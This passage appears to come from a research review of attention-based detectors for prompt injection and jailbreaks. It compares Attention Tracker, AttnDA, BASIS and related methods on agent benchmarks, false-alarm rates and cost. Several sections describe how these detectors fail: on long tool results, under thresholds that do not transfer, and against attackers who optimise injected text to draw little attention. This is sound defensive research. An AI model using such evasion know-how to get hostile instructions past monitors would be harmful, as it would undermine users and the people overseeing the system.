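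The closest comparison is between PADD and HSF, which uses activations from the chat model. PADD had the higher F1 score on all four models, with the smallest gap on the distilled Qwen model (91.0% against 87.1%) and the largest on Vicuna (97.5% against 46.6%). But Bao and colleagues built their own version of HSF because its developers hadn't released the code, and HSF had no safety prefix to compare against.

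The safety prefix may explain the whole difference between PADD and HSF. When "####" replaced the prefix, an average of 21.4% of attacks succeeded against PADD, compared with about 4.4% against HSF. A fairer comparison would also give HSF each prompt with and without the prefix and let it use the change in activations.

The outputs of attention heads probably contain more information than the attention weights. A head could give the same weight to the main noun in a request for a bread recipe and in a request for a poison recipe, but the content it takes from that noun would differ. This extra information could also cause false alarms, because a classifier trained on outputs may learn to flag dangerous topics instead of dangerous requests. Weights contain less information about the topic, but changes in prompt length and layout affect them more.

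A direct test would be to train the same type of classifier on the attention weights and on the outputs of the same heads, using the same prompts. These would need to include harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers, to expose a detector that recognises only the wrapper, and harmless questions on dangerous topics, to expose one that recognises only the topic.

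## How attention detectors hold up outside their original tests

A detector in everyday use has to handle prompts that differ from the ones its developers tested. They may be longer or come from another kind of application. Nearly all are harmless, but a few come from attackers who know how the detector works. Developers' own tests often cover few of these conditions. Kadali and Papalexakis, for example, tested their defence on 200 prompts from the same collection that supplied the jailbreak prompts in their training data.

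The best re-tests of an attention detector cover prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. They test one method, Attention Tracker, on agent tasks and newer models, going beyond the short synthetic prompts of its original tests.

### Attention Tracker's original tests

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, noticed that certain heads move their attention from the original instruction to the injected one during an attack. To find these heads, they had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and made a second copy of each with a simple injected command at the end. They gave the model an instruction with each sentence and recorded A_h, the total weight that head h gives to the instruction from the last token of the prompt. They kept a head if

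(μ_normal − k · σ_normal) − (μ_attack + k · σ_attack) > 0

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of A_h over the normal or the attacked sentences, and k is 4. Suppose a head's mean is 0.60 on normal sentences and 0.20 on attacked ones. If both standard deviations are 0.04, the result is 0.44 − 0.36 = 0.08, so the head qualifies. If both are 0.06, the result is 0.36 − 0.44 = −0.08, so the head does not qualify, even though the difference between its means is still 0.40.

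In Llama-3 8B, only about 0.3% of the heads qualify, which is three of 1,024. The detector averages their attention to the instruction and flags a prompt if the result is below a threshold:

focus score = (1/|H|) Σ_{h∈H} A_h

On five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, the focus score, computed from a selected set of attention heads, had an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on one public collection of injections and 0.97 to 0.99 on another, deepset. Prompt-Guard, a detector that Meta had trained on many known attacks, scored 0.97 and 0.75 on the same two collections. The choice of heads mattered a great deal. On deepset, averaging over all of Llama-3's heads gave an AUROC of 0.82, and a stricter selection with k = 5 gave 0.87.

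Later tests cast doubt on two other claims by Hung and colleagues: that the same heads work on any dataset and that the length of the data hardly affects the score.

### What applies to jailbreaks

An application that processes emails or web pages assembles the prompt itself, so it can mark which part is the instruction and which is outside data. The focus score depends on this because it measures attention to text the defender has marked and trusts. In a jailbreak, the user writes both the request and the wrapper, so the detector has no marked boundary between them. It also lacks the plain request, which Hu and colleagues' attention rate requires for comparison.

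A jailbreak detector therefore needs to measure attention to some other fixed text, such as the system prompt that Siska and Sankaran used. The accuracy figures for injection detection don't transfer to jailbreak detectors, but the causes of failure are more likely to, since jailbreak detectors also select heads or thresholds on one set of prompts and then have to work on another.

### Injections inside agent tasks

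An agent is a model that calls tools, reads the results and takes actions for the user. An attacker can hide an injection in anything the agent reads. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested Attention Tracker in this setting, with sponsorship from the security company HiddenLayer. They used the same five models as the original study and a slightly different score, which they found in its published code:

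focus score of head h = A_h(instruction) / (A_h(instruction) + A_h(data))

They also proposed a replacement classifier, AttnDA, which gives every head its own weight:

w_h = (μ_attack − μ_benign) / (v_attack + v_benign)

The means μ and variances v describe the head's focus score on attacked and benign prompts. The full formula adds a small constant for stability. AttnDA multiplies each head's focus score by its weight and adds up the results. A head whose scores show a large and consistent difference between attacked and benign prompts counts for more than one with a small or erratic difference.

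The table gives the average AUROC over the five models. For the first two result columns, the researchers fitted each method to the original kind of synthetic sentences. For the last two, they fitted it to separate examples from the dataset it was tested on.

| Test data | Attention Tracker, synthetic | AttnDA, synthetic | Attention Tracker, same dataset | AttnDA, same dataset |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
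| deepset (short prompts) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject (emails) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent (tool results) | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo (banking and workplace chat) | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker scored near chance on AgentDojo but again did very well on deepset, so a faulty re-implementation is unlikely to explain the AgentDojo result. AgentDojo's prompts are much longer, and the focus scores of its benign and attacked prompts largely overlapped in Llama-3. A long but harmless tool result can take attention away from the instruction, just as neutral filler does.

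Apart from length, AgentDojo differs from the other datasets in how attention shifts during an attack. In Qwen2 1.5B, 41.7% of the heads put relatively more attention on the instruction when an AgentDojo prompt contained an attack. Such heads held 27.1% of AttnDA's total squared weight on AgentDojo, compared with at most 3.6% on the other datasets. Attention Tracker discards them because it uses only heads whose attention moves away from the instruction. The distraction pattern therefore seems typical of short injections, but not of all injections.

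AttnDA's score of 0.94 on AgentDojo is promising but imprecise. The dataset had only 51 samples, which the researchers split between training and testing, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.84 to 1.00. When they fitted AttnDA to one of the other three public datasets instead, it scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. Even with a better classifier, a detector still seems to need examples from the setting where it will run.

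A more elaborate classifier can do worse on new data. For Qwen2 1.5B, Kawasaki and Lee tried a version that also modelled how the heads vary together. Fitted to AgentDojo, it scored 0.92 there but 0.51 on LLMail-Inject and 0.41 on InjecAgent. The simpler version scored 0.88, 0.86 and 0.84, respectively.

They also trained a classifier on activations from the last layer, which gives some evidence on whether attention weights or activations are the better signal. When the training and test data came from different datasets, this classifier's average AUROC was 0.58, compared with 0.75 for Attention Tracker and 0.79 for AttnDA. They suggest that attention weights contain less information about particular words, so a classifier has fewer accidental features to learn. However, other detectors test several layers and choose a middle one, and doing the same here might have closed part of the gap.

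### Whether a threshold transfers

The study casts doubt on using a single threshold everywhere, but its evidence is indirect because Kawasaki and Lee report only AUROC and never apply a threshold from one dataset to another. On AgentDojo, the AUROC is near 0.5, so no threshold would separate attacks from benign prompts well, even one chosen for that dataset.

A detector can have a high AUROC on each of two datasets and still need a different threshold for each. Suppose short benign prompts have focus scores between 0.8 and 0.9, and short attacks score between 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose also that with long tool results, benign prompts score between 0.4 and 0.5, and attacks between 0.2 and 0.3. The AUROC is 1 in both cases, but a threshold of 0.7, which separates the short prompts perfectly, would flag every prompt with long tool results.

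In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured this problem in four jailbreak detectors that use internal signals other than attention weights. They set each detector's threshold to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied it to prompts that real users had sent to chatbots. One detector, which compares a prompt's activations in Llama-2 with those of known benign and malicious prompts, flagged 23.6% of the harmless prompts in one collection and 20.0% in another.

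Setting the threshold on real users' prompts controlled false alarms better, but most attacks of some types then went undetected. Changing the reference prompts to catch more attacks of one type could also reduce detection of other types.

### Failed and successful injections

A prompt can contain an injection that the model doesn't follow. Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, used this distinction in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* to compare five internal signals on two recent open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. For each model, they collected 2,000 injections and had a language model judge whether the answer carried out the injected instruction. The injections succeeded 800 times on Qwen and 569 times on Gemma.

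Besides Attention Tracker, they adapted four methods that read activations:

- The exposure probe is a classifier trained to recognise that an agent has just read an injection.
- The role probe measures how closely the outside text resembles a system message in the model's activations.
- The concept readout translates activations into words and looks for ones such as "injection" and "fraud".
- PIShield is a classifier trained to separate injected from clean prompts by the activation at the last token.

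The table shows each signal's AUROC against the same 1,000 harmless prompts, which had the same layout as the attacks.

| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Concept readout | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
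| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five detectors at catching successful injections on both models, but among the weakest at catching failed ones. PIShield showed the opposite pattern. This makes sense because a model has to use the injected text to follow it, and attention carries information from that text to the end of the prompt. When a model ignores an injection, its internal representations may still contain a strong sign of the attack while the last token attends little to the injected text.

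Gupta and Tembey caution that successful and failed attacks may also differ in wording, length or type. They had strengthened some failed attacks with a standard addition, and the strengthened attacks made up 234 of the 569 successes on Gemma but only 53 of the 800 on Qwen. If Attention Tracker were mainly detecting that addition, its advantage on successful attacks should be much larger on Gemma. The advantage was about 0.25 on both models, so the addition probably isn't the main explanation.

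Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *BASIS*, build the distinction into a defence. They compute the same instruction-to-data ratio for every head and train two linear classifiers on it. One estimates the chance that an injection is present, and the other, which they train only on attacks, estimates the chance that the model will follow it. BASIS blocks a prompt only if

p_present > τ₁ and p_followed > τ₂

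where τ₁ and τ₂ are thresholds. On six open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, the first classifier detected injections with an AUROC of 1.000. Its score was much worse at predicting which attacks would succeed, with an AUROC of 0.707, while the second classifier reached 0.953. In Qwen3 8B, the first typically used about 10 heads and the second between 100 and 300. Attention seems to contain information about both questions, but in largely different heads.

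This can prevent many unnecessary refusals. In one test, Qwen3 8B had to classify the sentiment of a text under an instruction with no protective wording. Without any defence, it ignored 322 of 500 injections. A detector that blocks every injection would stop the model from completing those 322 tasks. BASIS blocked 12.4% of the ignored injections and let through eight successful attacks, or 1.6% of the 500. Averaged over four tasks and six models, it blocked 18.4% of the failed injections and 93.2% of the successful ones.

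The two studies' results differ on how well Attention Tracker detects failed injections. Qin and colleagues also tested it and found an AUROC of 1.000 on all six models, even though many of their injections failed. The results probably differ because Qin and colleagues inserted a few standard kinds of injection into four text-processing tasks, whereas Gupta and Tembey used attacks inside material such as support tickets, server logs and code. Two detectors scored 1.000 on every model in Qin and colleagues' test, so it was probably too easy to show how well they would work elsewhere.

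Jailbreak attempts also don't always succeed. A natural next test would be to train a second classifier, as BASIS does, to predict which jailbreak attempts will.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

A novelist may ask how a character could poison someone, and a nurse may ask which dose of a drug is fatal. Hard benign prompts like these are a stricter test of a detector than ordinary benign prompts.

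*What Intermediate Layers Know* (Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter for a different internal signal. The study converts the activations in a middle layer into a prediction of the next token at each position, then calculates the prediction's entropy, which is high when many tokens seem about equally likely. On two of three models, the best feature is the share of steps from one token to the next at which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. The table gives this feature's average AUROC.

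| Model | Against ordinary benign prompts | Against hard benign prompts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually scored the hard benign prompts as more harmful than the harmful ones. Reversing the score wouldn't help, because it would raise Llama's AUROC of 0.348 to 0.652 but lower its 0.941 to 0.059.

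Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the feature reflects how a prompt is built rather than whether it is harmful. They regard the drop as more a diagnosis than a failure, because most prompts in normal use are routine. That is reasonable for the overall error rate, but the errors would mainly affect people with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects. The study is presented as being about jailbreaks, but its harmful prompts come from collections of mostly plain harmful requests, so it provides little evidence about jailbreak wrappers.

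Attention detectors don't necessarily share this weakness. PADD rejected few or none of the harmless questions in XSTest, though AISA had more trouble with similar ones.

Good results on ordinary tasks don't guarantee that any method will perform well on other tests. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) examines defences for diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. It reports that two defences refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and coding prompts but raised refusals on XSTest by 8 and 16 percentage points.

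### Why most alarms can be false

Attacks are rare among ordinary prompts, so even a low false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 2% of benign prompts. Among 100,000 prompts, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flag 1,998 of the 99,900 benign prompts. Only 95 of its 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, would be real.

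In general,

share of alarms that are real = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where p is the share of prompts that are attacks, and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With the same p and TPR, the false positive rate makes an enormous difference.

| False positive rate | False alarms per 100,000 prompts | Share of alarms that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23.6% | 23,576 | 0.4% |
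| 2% | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 90% |

The first row uses the rate that Tehabsim and colleagues measured after setting a threshold on curated prompts. The problem doesn't show up on a balanced test set. If half the prompts are attacks, a detector with a 2% false positive rate and a 95% true positive rate has a precision of 98%.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every attack at a low false positive rate. If 1% of benign prompts score higher than every attack and the other 99% score lower than all of them, the AUROC is 0.99, but the detector can't catch any attack without also flagging that 1%.

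It takes many benign prompts to show that a detector's false positive rate is low enough. The detector would have to make no errors on about 3,000 of them before we could be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.1%. Gupta and Tembey used 1,000 benign prompts and set no threshold. Kawasaki and Lee used far fewer for their agent tasks.

False alarms are more disruptive in agents, because a single task can involve many checks. If an agent reads 20 tool results and the detector has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, assuming the errors are independent. The harm depends on what an alarm triggers. Blocking a third of harmless tasks would make the agent unusable, but sending 2% of tool results to a slower and more accurate detector might be practical.

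### Attackers who know the measure

Researchers have deliberately lowered attention measures in published work, so an attacker who knows which measure a detector uses can target it. A test on a fixed list of attacks doesn't cover this kind of targeting. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, makes the same point and adds attacks that change when they fail.

Neither re-test of Attention Tracker let attackers see the detector's scores, but Qin and colleagues gave attackers this access when testing BASIS, using two automated attack methods and two targets for evasion. BASIS caught every successful injection in three of the four combinations. In the fourth, it caught 33 of 45, or 73%, compared with 94% for ordinary attacks. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. All of these tests used one model and one task.

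An attacker may also find it hard to lower attention without weakening the attack. *AttnTrace* (2025) describes a method that uses attention to trace which passage in a long prompt led to an answer. Its developers optimised malicious text to draw little attention while producing the answer they wanted, and report that the method still worked. They argue that text which draws little attention can hardly influence the answer. This is plausible but not always true, because a token with a small attention weight can still contribute a lot.

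### Cost and access

Attention detectors need slower code that stores the full table of attention weights for every head, because fast attention code works through the weights in small blocks and doesn't return them. Kawasaki and Lee found that using the slower code raised peak memory from 1.7 to 9.6 gigabytes for a prompt of 2,048 tokens. A classifier on activations needed 2.2 gigabytes. Researchers often describe attention detectors as needing almost no extra resources, since the model computes attention anyway, but that description leaves out the slower code and added memory.

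Much of this overhead is avoidable, because Attention Tracker and AttnDA need only the attention weights from the last token. For a model with 336 heads, that is about 0.7 million weights at this length, compared with 1.4 billion in the full tables. Kawasaki and Lee leave implementing this to future work. It would help PADD less, because one of PADD's measures uses the attention at every position.

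Some newer models also have fewer attention weights to read. In Qwen3.6, only every fourth layer has full attention, so Gupta and Tembey had to choose attention heads from those layers. Attention Tracker still worked well on successful injections in that model, but a method that relies on heads in particular layers might not transfer to such models.

As Hung and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders can't run any of these detectors on a closed model unless the developer provides the attention weights or a score based on them. They could run a detector on a separate open model, as Siska and Sankaran do, but it would show how the open model processes the prompt, which is weaker evidence about whether the closed model will comply.

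Developers can read any internal signal in their own models, but they may not choose attention weights. In 2025, Anthropic researchers described a jailbreak detector that applies simple classifiers to a model's intermediate activations. Kawasaki and Lee cite it among work on activation-based detection. It shows that one developer has studied this approach, but not whether the company uses it in its products.

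The models in these attention studies are also small compared with the leading commercial ones. The largest has 35 billion parameters, and most have fewer than 10 billion. Gupta and Tembey note that their results may not hold for models of other sizes or families, and they lacked the computing power to test larger ones.
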